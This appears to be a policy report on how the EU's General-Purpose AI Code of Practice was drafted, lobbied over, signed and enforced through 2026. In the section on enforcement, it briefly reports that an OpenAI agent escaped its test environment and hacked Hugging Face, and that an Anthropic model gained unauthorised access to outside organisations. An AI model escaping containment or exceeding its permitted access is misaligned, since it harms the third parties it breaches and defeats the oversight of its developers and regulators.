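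American pressure is the hardest cause to assess. Bertuzzi's report links it to the delay as background to the Commission's efforts to win the companies' support, but does not say that the Commission postponed the Code because Washington asked it to. The letter arrived too late to explain the late third draft, though the earlier threats could have made the Commission more cautious. The letter may well have given the Commission another reason not to rush out a text that the largest American developers would refuse to sign.

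The delay gave the companies and the US government more time to press for changes, but it left providers that intended to comply with less time to prepare, because the Act's duties still began on 2 August. A Code published on 2 May would have given them three months. The final Code came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect.

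## What changed between the third draft and the final Code

In the final Code of 10 July 2025, the chairs kept external evaluation compulsory and made most copyright commitments firmer than in the third draft. They also deleted the measure on acquired datasets and reduced the promise not to punish whistleblowers to an example of good practice.

### The last round of talks

Providers had more contact with the drafters in these months than anyone else. According to Caroli and Uuk, the chairs and the AI Office spent the two months before publication trying to accommodate industry's concerns as far as possible, partly in workshops that only model providers could attend. Caroli and Uuk consider this understandable because the companies would have to carry out the measures, but they point out that civil society had no equivalent.

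On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati made the more serious accusation that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and received exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They do not name the companies or explain how they know, and their article argues for resisting the companies' lobbying, so the claim about access needs more support.

The evidence of private meetings is better. In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), Luca Bertuzzi of MLex says that the Commission proposed a grace period to providers in such meetings and admitted it only after press reports. Early access to the text would have been a bigger advantage than a meeting, because a company with the new version could have objected to a particular phrase before the chairs finished, while participants with only the March draft had to guess what was changing.

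Two groups of European business leaders asked for more time. On 30 June, 33 start-up founders and investors called the Code "incomplete". On 3 July, 46 chief executives published a letter asking Ursula von der Leyen to have the Commission propose a two-year pause. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) lists Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral among the signatories' companies, and quotes their warning that complex regulation was putting "Europe's AI ambitions at risk". According to Euronews, the pause would have covered the Act's duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and for high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026.

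Apart from Mistral, these companies are not known for developing general-purpose models, so they probably had more at stake in the rules on high-risk systems. Mistral's position was harder to follow. Caroli and Uuk point out that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. Within days of the Code's publication, Mistral announced that it would sign.

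The letter came too late to have much chance of delaying the duties for models. The Act sets the dates, so Parliament and the member states would have had to amend it within 30 days. The duties began on 2 August as planned.

### External evaluation before release

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. The requirement applies separately to each systemic risk the provider has identified, and there are two exemptions:

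- **Similar safety:** The provider shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
- **No evaluator available:** The provider starts looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The final Code does not exempt a provider for having a strong internal team, so Microsoft did not get its main request. For the same reason, the companies' legal objection based on Recital 114 still has some force against the final text.

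To claim similar safety, a provider first needs a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has passed the Code's full risk assessment, as long as the AI Office has received the report. It can also be a model that was on the market before the Code was published, even if nobody assessed it under the Code. As in the third draft, the provider must know the model well enough to make the comparison. The provider must also have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

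The provider then compares its new model with the reference model. The new model qualifies if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- no known difference between the models, and no other evidence, suggests that the risk is materially greater.

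The provider has to include a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

Suppose a company's main model scores 80 on a general benchmark and 60 on a test of hacking skills. A cheaper version that scores 74 and 55 would probably qualify for the exemption, so outsiders would not have to test it for cyber risk. A successor that scores 90 and 60 is no better at hacking, but it would not qualify for cyber or any other risk because its general capability has risen by more than a minor amount. The exemption is therefore much more useful for smaller versions and modest updates than for a company's next flagship.

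Established developers still started with an advantage. In their statement on the final text, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three were therefore on the market early enough to serve as reference models without passing the Code's assessment. The third draft had set the cut-off for such models at 2 May.

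The final Code corrected a weakness in the third draft by treating each risk separately. The third draft had exempted only whole models from outside testing. Under the final Code, a company whose new model is better only at helping users develop biological weapons needs outsiders to test that risk, but it can use its own team for cyber risk if the model's general scores have not risen.

The chairs also strengthened the rules on independence. The final Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, and mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. It is unclear whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one provider would meet this definition.

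The Code gives 20 business days as an example of how long a provider might search for an outside evaluator, which matches the four weeks that interface had proposed. In its Model Report to the AI Office, a provider has to justify not using an outside evaluator or, if it used one, explain its choice of evaluator and attach any available report from the evaluator, as far as confidentiality allows.

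The third draft used leading journals and conferences as the benchmark for the quality of tests. The chairs replaced this with a general standard of "high scientific and technical rigour". The PhD that Microsoft had objected to is still on the indicative list of qualifications for evaluation teams, but the separate criteria for outside evaluators require expertise without naming a degree.

After release, providers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are also exempt from this requirement. A provider can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by up to 30 business days.

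### Copyright

The companies' clearest success on copyright was the deletion of Measure I.2.4 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which covered acquired datasets. According to Slaughter and May, the final chapter has five measures instead of six. On acquired datasets, it contains only a reminder that copyright law still applies to content scraped by others. A provider that buys a collection of books can therefore comply with every specific measure without asking where the books came from.

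Most of the other measures became firmer:

| Subject | Third draft | Final Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired datasets | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers followed robots.txt | No measure | Deleted |
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude officially recognised sites | Exclude them | Firmer |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to comply | Comply, but with conditions on which methods count | Firmer, but possibly for fewer methods |
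| Details of crawlers and opt-outs | Let affected rightsholders obtain them | Publish them and offer automatic notice of updates | Firmer |
| Infringing output | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation that causes repeated infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards | Broader |
| Infringing uses of open-source models | No duty | Warn users in the documentation | Added |
| Complaints | Accept them | Also act on them diligently and within a reasonable time | Firmer |
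| Search engines | Encouraged to protect "findability" | Encouraged to avoid direct harm to indexing | Softer |

The chairs also dropped the condition that a piracy site have no substantial legitimate uses. A site that mixes pirated films with legal ones can now count as one if a European court or authority has recognised it as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Rightsholders had objected to requiring official recognition, but the final Code kept this requirement.

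Google had asked for a duty of "reasonable efforts" on opt-outs, but the final wording is stricter for any opt-out method that qualifies. To qualify, a method must either be adopted by an international or European standards body, or be widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed on in EU-level talks. In the second case, it must also be "technically implementable", which addresses much of Google's complaint about unworkable opt-outs.

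The measure on infringing output changed for a legal reason. The chair told the closing plenary that "memorisation" was a technical term without a legal definition (COMMUNIA, 2025). Providers now have to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, whatever happened during training. They could do this by filtering a model's output, without changing how the model learned. The new wording also omits "repeatedly", so even a single infringing passage can be grounds for questioning whether the safeguards were adequate.

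Freshfields noted that the requirement for open-source developers to add a warning to their documentation was new. It also expected practical difficulties for companies with many versions of a model, because they must set out the copyright policy for all of them in one document.

Rightsholders gained less from the complaints procedure than its firmer wording suggests, because it still covers only complaints about breaches of the copyright chapter. But the final text does include a statement to providers that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law, as rightsholders had warned.

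### The list of systemic risks

The final Code kept the third draft's four mandatory risks, including harmful manipulation, which Microsoft had wanted to make optional, and loss of control, which the Central and Eastern European industry groups had questioned.

In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), lawmakers had objected to making other risks voluntary. The final Code addressed this with a procedure for identifying risks rather than a longer list of them. Under Measure 2.1, every provider must compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. It then decides which of these risks are systemic and describes how it did so in the Model Report.

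As under the third draft, a provider can exclude discrimination from its systemic risks by arguing that the risk is not specific to the most capable models. The chairs gave this argument some support when they urged the Commission, in their statement, to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". But a provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk must now set criteria for how much of that risk is acceptable. The third draft required risk tiers only for the four mandatory risks.

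### Serious incidents and near-misses

Microsoft had asked the chairs to remove reports on near-misses, and the final Code does not require separate reports on them. However, providers must consider near-misses when identifying risks. A provider must also update its Model Report if a near-miss gives reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

If a model helped to plan an attack that was then foiled, the AI Office would probably learn how the user had got past the safeguards, but it might not learn this quickly. The provider would first have to decide that the event undermined its earlier reasoning, then revise the report within a "reasonable amount of time". Once the provider has approved the revision, it has five business days to share it.

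The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much stricter. After learning of its model's involvement, a provider normally has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. These deadlines also apply if the provider has good reason to suspect that its model led to the harm, so Microsoft failed to limit compulsory reports to confirmed incidents.

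### What companies must publish

At the closing plenary on 3 July, participants heard an overview of the final text. The Commission said the provisions on public transparency had been removed because they had no legal basis in the AI Act. It did not describe the removal as a concession to industry.

The next day, SaferAI, The Future Society and other organisations objected in an open letter, which appears in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025). They argued that publication would add little work for companies, which had to write their frameworks and reports for the AI Office anyway, and would help outsiders find mistakes. This practical argument is good, although it leaves out the work of removing trade secrets. Part of their legal argument is weak because it relies on Article 95, which covers codes of conduct for AI systems, not this Code.

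On 9 July, a cross-party group of lawmakers also complained about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and about weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*).

The text published a day later still contains a measure on publication. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and do not have to publish a summary of the report on a model that qualifies as similarly safe. The protests may have saved the measure, or the Commission may have described a narrower change too broadly at the plenary.

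The final Code's necessity condition is very close to the one in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the company still makes the first decision about what is necessary.

### Reviews, security and whistleblowers

Companies must give the AI Office their full frameworks and Model Reports, which is more than the public gets. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is similarly safe for every identified risk. Microsoft had opposed routine six-monthly reports. Companies must also check every year whether they have followed their own frameworks. The equivalent commitment in the third draft covered only whether the framework was adequate.

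The third draft would have had companies meet at least the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. The final Code lets each company set its own security goal, but the goal must cover attacks by outsiders not working for a state. The glossary describes these attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Companies can also replace most of the listed protections with others that achieve the same result. The final version is more flexible, as Microsoft had wanted, but not obviously a lower standard.

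The third draft contained a firm promise that companies would not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the final Code lists non-retaliation as only one example of a "healthy risk culture". The chairs acknowledged that existing legal protection was limited and recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers.

### Which demands succeeded

The table compares the main requests with the final text. Google's requests and Microsoft's requests on datasets date from February. Most of the others came after the third draft.

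| Request | Made by | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make external evaluation optional or remove it | Microsoft, Google, Central and Eastern European groups | Required, with two exemptions | Refused |
| Remove the measure on acquired datasets | Microsoft | Removed | Met |
| Accept only opt-out methods that developers agree to | Central and Eastern European groups | General agreement or a formal standard is enough | Mostly refused |
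| Delete the measure on memorisation | Central and Eastern European groups | Replaced by safeguards on output | Refused in substance |
| Make harmful manipulation optional | Microsoft | Mandatory | Refused |
| Assess the model, not the products built on it | Microsoft, Google, Central and Eastern European groups | Covers models only, but includes their foreseeable use in products | Partly met |
| Drop near-miss reports | Microsoft | No separate reports, but near-misses can trigger updates | Partly met |
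| More flexibility and less prescription | US government, Microsoft, Google | Looser standards for security and testing | Partly met |
| Better protection of trade secrets | US government, Microsoft, Google | Public summaries can omit sensitive commercial information | Partly met |
| Clarity on copyright law | US government | Following the Code is not proof of compliance with copyright law | Partly met |
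| Pause the AI Act | US government, 46 chief executives | Duties for models began on time | Refused |

The companies did best when they asked for more freedom in how to carry out a duty. Apart from the measure on datasets, they mostly failed to have whole duties removed.

### Reactions to the final text

After speaking to people on all sides, Bertuzzi had the impression that "no one is happy". Civil society was mildly satisfied, rightsholders were not, and model providers were the unhappiest. The providers' complaints were fairly consistent with the final text, since it still required external evaluation. But companies still negotiating over whether to sign also had a reason not to sound pleased.

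While CCIA Europe complained of the burden on providers, the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code lacked clarity because it had less detail on what a company's risk framework should contain. Companies had asked for a less prescriptive text, and this led to some uncertainty.

Critics of the companies were divided. Caroli and Uuk considered the Code "substantially weakened" from earlier versions, though they wrote hours before its publication. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, the lawmakers Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara welcomed it as a "compromise" but worried about how it would work in practice. The human rights organisation WITNESS also saw progress, but warned in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the real test was still to come.

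Rightsholders were the harshest critics of the final Code. On 30 July, forty organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it, together with the Commission's guidelines and its template for summaries of training data. Their statement, in the European Writers' Council's *A betrayal of the EU AI Act’s objectives* (2025), says that the Commission largely ignored their feedback, to the sole benefit of AI developers. The removal of the measure on datasets supports this complaint. But the statement does not mention that the commitments on piracy sites, opt-outs and infringing output became firmer after March, in rightsholders' favour.

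The chairs called the safety chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They warned that the Code would not be enough without more people to enforce it, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had by then been trying to fill a management post in that unit for almost a year.

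## Signatures, refusals and pressure on the Code since July 2025

Google and Microsoft signed the final Code, although the chairs had refused their request to make external evaluation optional. Most other large Western developers also signed. Meta declined to sign but continued to lobby for changes to the Code.

### Who signed

The European Commission set no deadline for signing but asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow the Code when the Act's duties began. Some 26 companies were in the first group, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) also names Anthropic.

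The European Commission's current list of signatories has 21 companies plus xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk. It is shorter than an older list, which included a firm called Accexible that is no longer listed. The Commission gives no reasons for the departures, but some small firms may have found that they don't count as providers of general-purpose models. All the large developers that signed in 2025 are still on the list. None of China's best-known developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on it, even though the AI Act applies to any general-purpose models they offer in the EU.

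Google announced in a blog post on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it also warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. This was milder than Kent Walker's criticism in February, which had included an objection to third-party testing. The text Google signed still included that testing, so its removal can't have been a condition for signing. The same is true of Microsoft, which had argued in detail against compulsory external evaluation. The exemption for similarly safe models probably made signing easier, since large developers already had models on the market to compare new ones with.

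xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Decoder quotes its statement that the Act and the Code have a portion that promotes AI safety, but that other requirements are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions are "clearly over-reach". The company therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

xAI's choice was slightly odd for a company worried about overreach. The safety chapter requires external evaluation, and companies had one of their best legal arguments against that requirement, while the chairs had already deleted the copyright measure on acquired datasets. xAI may have worried more about lawsuits over its training data than about the limits of the chairs' mandate.

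### Meta's refusal

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Joel Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign it. Kroet (2025) quotes his view that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His two legal reasons, which also appear in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), were that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to Wiegand's *Meta opposes the EU's AI plans*, Kaplan also thought the Code would hinder AI innovation in Europe.

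Meta had already made most of these objections in February. Kaplan said then that the text went beyond the Act, and Meta's confidential paper on the second draft called it a threat to innovation. The emphasis on legal uncertainty was new. In the passages these reports quote, Kaplan did not repeat his February complaint about hurdles for Western open-source models.

Meta's complaint about scope is partly right about external evaluation. Its complaint about uncertainty is harder to understand, since signing is supposed to clarify what the AI Office will check. Kaplan may have meant that the Code's looser phrases, such as "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing output, would give regulators and rightsholders new things to argue about. But he again named no measure in the statements the press quoted, so it is difficult to say what change would have satisfied Meta.

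Filings by Meta's German subsidiary, Facebook Germany GmbH, suggest that the company objected to the AI Act itself as well as the Code. In the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), an entry first filed on 26 June 2025, the subsidiary calls for a pause in implementing the Act, an extension of the enforcement process, and better coherence with the copyright directive and the Digital Services Act. It had sent a two-page paper on the subject to the German digital ministry on 19 May, to members of the Bundestag on 23 May, and to the economics ministry in June. If that paper already asked for a pause, Meta wanted one nearly two months before it could have read the final Code.

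### Lobbying after publication

Meta kept lobbying on the Code after refusing to sign it. On 5 September 2025, Facebook Germany sent the economics ministry a three-page paper, which it declared on 30 September in the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025). According to the description there, the company wants the EU to revise and harmonise the Code, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models and the "Transparency Templates".

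Meta has reasons to lobby over the voluntary Code even though it has rejected it. The Code is also a benchmark for companies that don't sign, so a narrower one would make it easier for Meta to argue that it complies with the Act. Meta might also be able to sign a revised Code. The guidelines matter to every provider because they explain whom the Act's rules cover.

Facebook Germany sent the digital ministry two more papers under the older entry, on 3 February and 26 March 2026. By then the EU was negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a much better chance to change the Act than the chairs could have offered.

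The US administration also objected to the final Code, but on different grounds. In April, the US Mission's letter had criticised what companies would have to do under the third draft. By 1 August 2025, Bertuzzi reported, the administration was accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies could refuse, as Meta did, but they were under some pressure to sign because, according to Bertuzzi, signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

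American pressure on the Code after the summer of 2025 is harder to document. The policy in Trump's February 2025 memorandum was broad enough to cover the AI Act, so a demand in trade talks for looser digital rules could have included the Code without naming it. Such a demand would be weak evidence of pressure on any particular measure. The European Commission still publishes the text of 10 July 2025 as the Code, so no later lobbying has yet changed its wording.

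### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission's summary of its proposal included no changes to model providers' duties, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the adopted law did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The 46 chief executives who had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 got part of what they wanted. The law delayed the rules on standalone high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, were not delayed, so Meta's request for a pause failed where it would have helped the company most as a model developer.

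Two parts of the Commission's proposal would have affected model providers without adding to their duties. One would have let them process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias under certain conditions. This would have made it easier to test a model for discrimination, a risk that the final Code leaves largely to the provider's judgement. The other would have put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems built on general-purpose models. The Commission estimated that its new tasks under the proposal would require 53 full-time staff, and that it could reassign only 15 of them from other work.

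### The first enforcement steps

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes how the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. An implementing regulation setting out the procedures, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, entered into force eight days later. It covers the technical means by which providers must give the Commission access to a model, and how the Commission selects independent experts.

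The Commission can send experts of its own choosing to test a non-signatory's model, which weakens one possible reason for refusing to sign. A company outside the Code avoids its requirement to hire external evaluators, but a signatory can choose some of the people who test its model.

The Commission may not be able to do this often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100.

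On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that developers of the "most advanced" models were among the recipients, but did not name them (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores such a request can get a second one and then a fine.

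Virkkunen said that some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. This suggests that the AI Office chose which companies to question based on what it already knew about them. It may often know less about non-signatories, but neither Virkkunen's remarks nor Euractiv's report indicates that it singled them out. Meta was one of five developers that did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had heard from the Commission.

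The Commission sent the copyright requests to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Only 22 companies, including xAI, are on the Code's list of signatories, so several of the recipients cannot have signed. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published summaries with little detail or none. A year after the duty to publish summaries began, rightsholders therefore still had little way of knowing who had used their work.

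Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests from the companies' side. Mätzler's firm represents providers from outside the EU and found the AI Office very cooperative before August. By Mätzler's account, the AI Office now expected providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

The phrase is a lawyer's summary and may only be shorthand for the Act's "alternative adequate means". If it reflects the AI Office's view, companies like Meta have grounds to object, because the Act does not require them to match each of the Code's measures.

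### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first prominent cases concern two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews.

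Signing the Code has therefore not protected companies from formal questions. The promise of lighter treatment may still have value, because a regulator could hardly have ignored incidents like these, whether or not the company had signed. A fairer test would compare how the AI Office treats a signatory and a non-signatory after a year in which neither had such an incident.

The cases also raise a legal question that affects much of the Code. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission knew that the exemption was unclear and had promised guidance on it in its Omnibus proposal, at the request of people it consulted.

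If the lawyers are right, the Code's pre-release measures have a weaker legal basis than even the companies claimed in 2025. These measures include most external evaluation and the risk assessments done during training. The best counterargument is that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. One way to reconcile the two positions is to exempt models that never reach the market, but let the AI Office ask how a provider tested any model it later sells in the EU. This would support most of the Code's pre-release measures, but it would be less help to the AI Office after an accident involving a model the company never released.

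### Interpretation instead of revision

The AI Office has so far filled gaps in the Code by explaining it. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Meta gave up a place on the taskforce by not signing, although it can still lobby governments.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one example of the new guidance, covers the Code's eighth commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a provider divides this work into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report recommends priorities for companies and includes a detailed checklist.

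It reaches these recommendations using the methods lawyers normally apply to legislation, examining the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, along with general principles of EU law such as proportionality. This is a sensible way to read a vague document, and it lends some support to Martin Ebers's prediction that the Code would come to work like law, whatever its formal status. Companies that asked for a less prescriptive Code in 2025 may find some of the missing detail in a checklist a year later.

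### Whether signatories use external evaluators

Nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can tell how often signatories use external evaluators or rely on the exemptions. Signatories explain the choice in Model Reports that only the AI Office sees in full.

OpenAI has disclosed the most relevant plans. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, it described how its work on safety, security and transparency followed the Code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). In September it published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The Code also allows a delay for research after release, so this principle is not unreasonable in itself, but how much time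 OpenAI takes will matter more.

On 16 November OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessors working in a secure environment on the company's premises. The pilot's rules cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

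On-site work addresses much of the concern about stolen weights and trade secrets, which companies had given as a reason to keep external evaluation voluntary. It is less clear whether the pilot meets the Code's requirement. The assessors are examining alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), safeguards and monitoring systems. This work bears most directly on loss of control, but the Code requires outside evaluation of every non-exempt systemic risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI may use other evaluators for those risks. The pilot also began more than 15 months after the Act's duties began to apply, though outsiders may have tested OpenAI's models before then.

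The AI Office has been working out who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports on a workshop the Office held in July to discuss a scoring system. Evaluators would need relevant expertise and freedom from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants suggested criteria for scoring financial independence, which might settle whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer is independent enough. The AI Office describes its views as provisional.

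The workshop offers some evidence on two of the companies' earlier arguments. Microsoft complained in April 2025 that nobody had developed proper standards for judging outside assessors, and the AI Office was still developing them more than a year later. The companies had also warned of a shortage of assessors, but the AI Office selected 20 organisations for the workshop, partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models and systemic risks. That is more than the warnings suggested, although some of the 20 may have little spare capacity, or no expertise in a field like virology.

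The European Commission also calls external evaluators a "key element" in assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and cites Article 55(1)(b) of the Act alongside the Code. The article requires providers to assess and mitigate these risks but does not mention external evaluators. The AI Office may mean only that evaluators help providers carry out this duty, which is a fair reading of the law. If it treated external evaluation as part of the duty, Meta would have to arrange it too, and the companies' 2025 objection would become a dispute about the Act's binding requirements.

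## How far lobbying explains the changes

Google and Microsoft had asked for many of the changes made between the second and third drafts, and two campaign groups soon argued that the companies had caused them. The groups were right that providers had better access to the chairs. It is harder to show that this access, or lobbying in general, caused a particular change, because other participants, the chairs and the Commission also had reasons to simplify the Code.

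### The April 2025 investigation

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, published an investigation of how the Code was drafted. They concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on and successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code than the EU could have had. They relied on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, several of them confidential, from Google, Microsoft, Meta and BusinessEurope.

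The investigators quote people from civil society and writers' organisations about the meetings, but no chair, AI Office official or company employee. They asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment and got no reply before publication. The chairs could not have said much anyway, because they had to sign confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

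Interviews and lobbying papers are good evidence of who attended which meetings and what the companies wanted, but much weaker evidence of why a provision changed, because a participant excluded from the provider workshops can't know what persuaded the chairs. The claim that the Code could have been stronger also depends on what the chairs would have written without lobbying.

The investigators mostly discuss provisions that got weaker. They don't mention that the third draft narrowed the exemptions from external evaluation, against the companies' wishes. The third draft also kept a prohibition on infringing uses of a model for all except open-source models. The investigators write that this prohibition became a duty of "reasonable efforts", but that wording belonged to a separate measure on memorisation. The investigation came out ten weeks before the final Code, so it could not cover the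 copyright commitments that became firmer afterwards.

### Access to the chairs

Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, to which a little over 30 companies were invited. Other participants mostly met the chairs in large online meetings, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes how little they could do there. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though insiders said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. If all of the nearly 400 approved organisations had attended a meeting, at most one in 40 could have had a question answered.

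Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, didn't get one, and wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders had already walked out by then. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them.

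Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesman, told Kroet that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which the Commission had announced. Everyone could also comment in writing, and the Commission gave participants two weeks after each meeting to do so. This was more equal in principle, but many non-profits had only one or two people following the whole process.

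A better defence of the arrangement is that Article 56 gives providers the main role in drawing up a code, and only providers can sign one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access.

The industry argued that it was the side at a disadvantage. CCIA Europe pointed out after its October 2024 round table that providers made up only 5% of the participants the AI Office had admitted, and Google told the Commission in January that other stakeholders outnumbered developers. But the chairs did not decide by vote, so being outnumbered mattered less to a company that could explain its objection to them directly.

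Access still gave providers a chance to influence the Code, though outsiders can't tell how they used it without the workshop minutes. Providers had access in every round, including the one that led to stricter rules on external evaluation, so access alone can't explain why some of their requests succeeded and others failed.

### The consultants

The AI Office hired three outside organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies the Code would cover:

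- **Wavestone** had worked since 2023 on bringing Microsoft's Copilot assistant to French companies. It won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already supporting the AI Office.
- **Intellera** had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- **CEPS** had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

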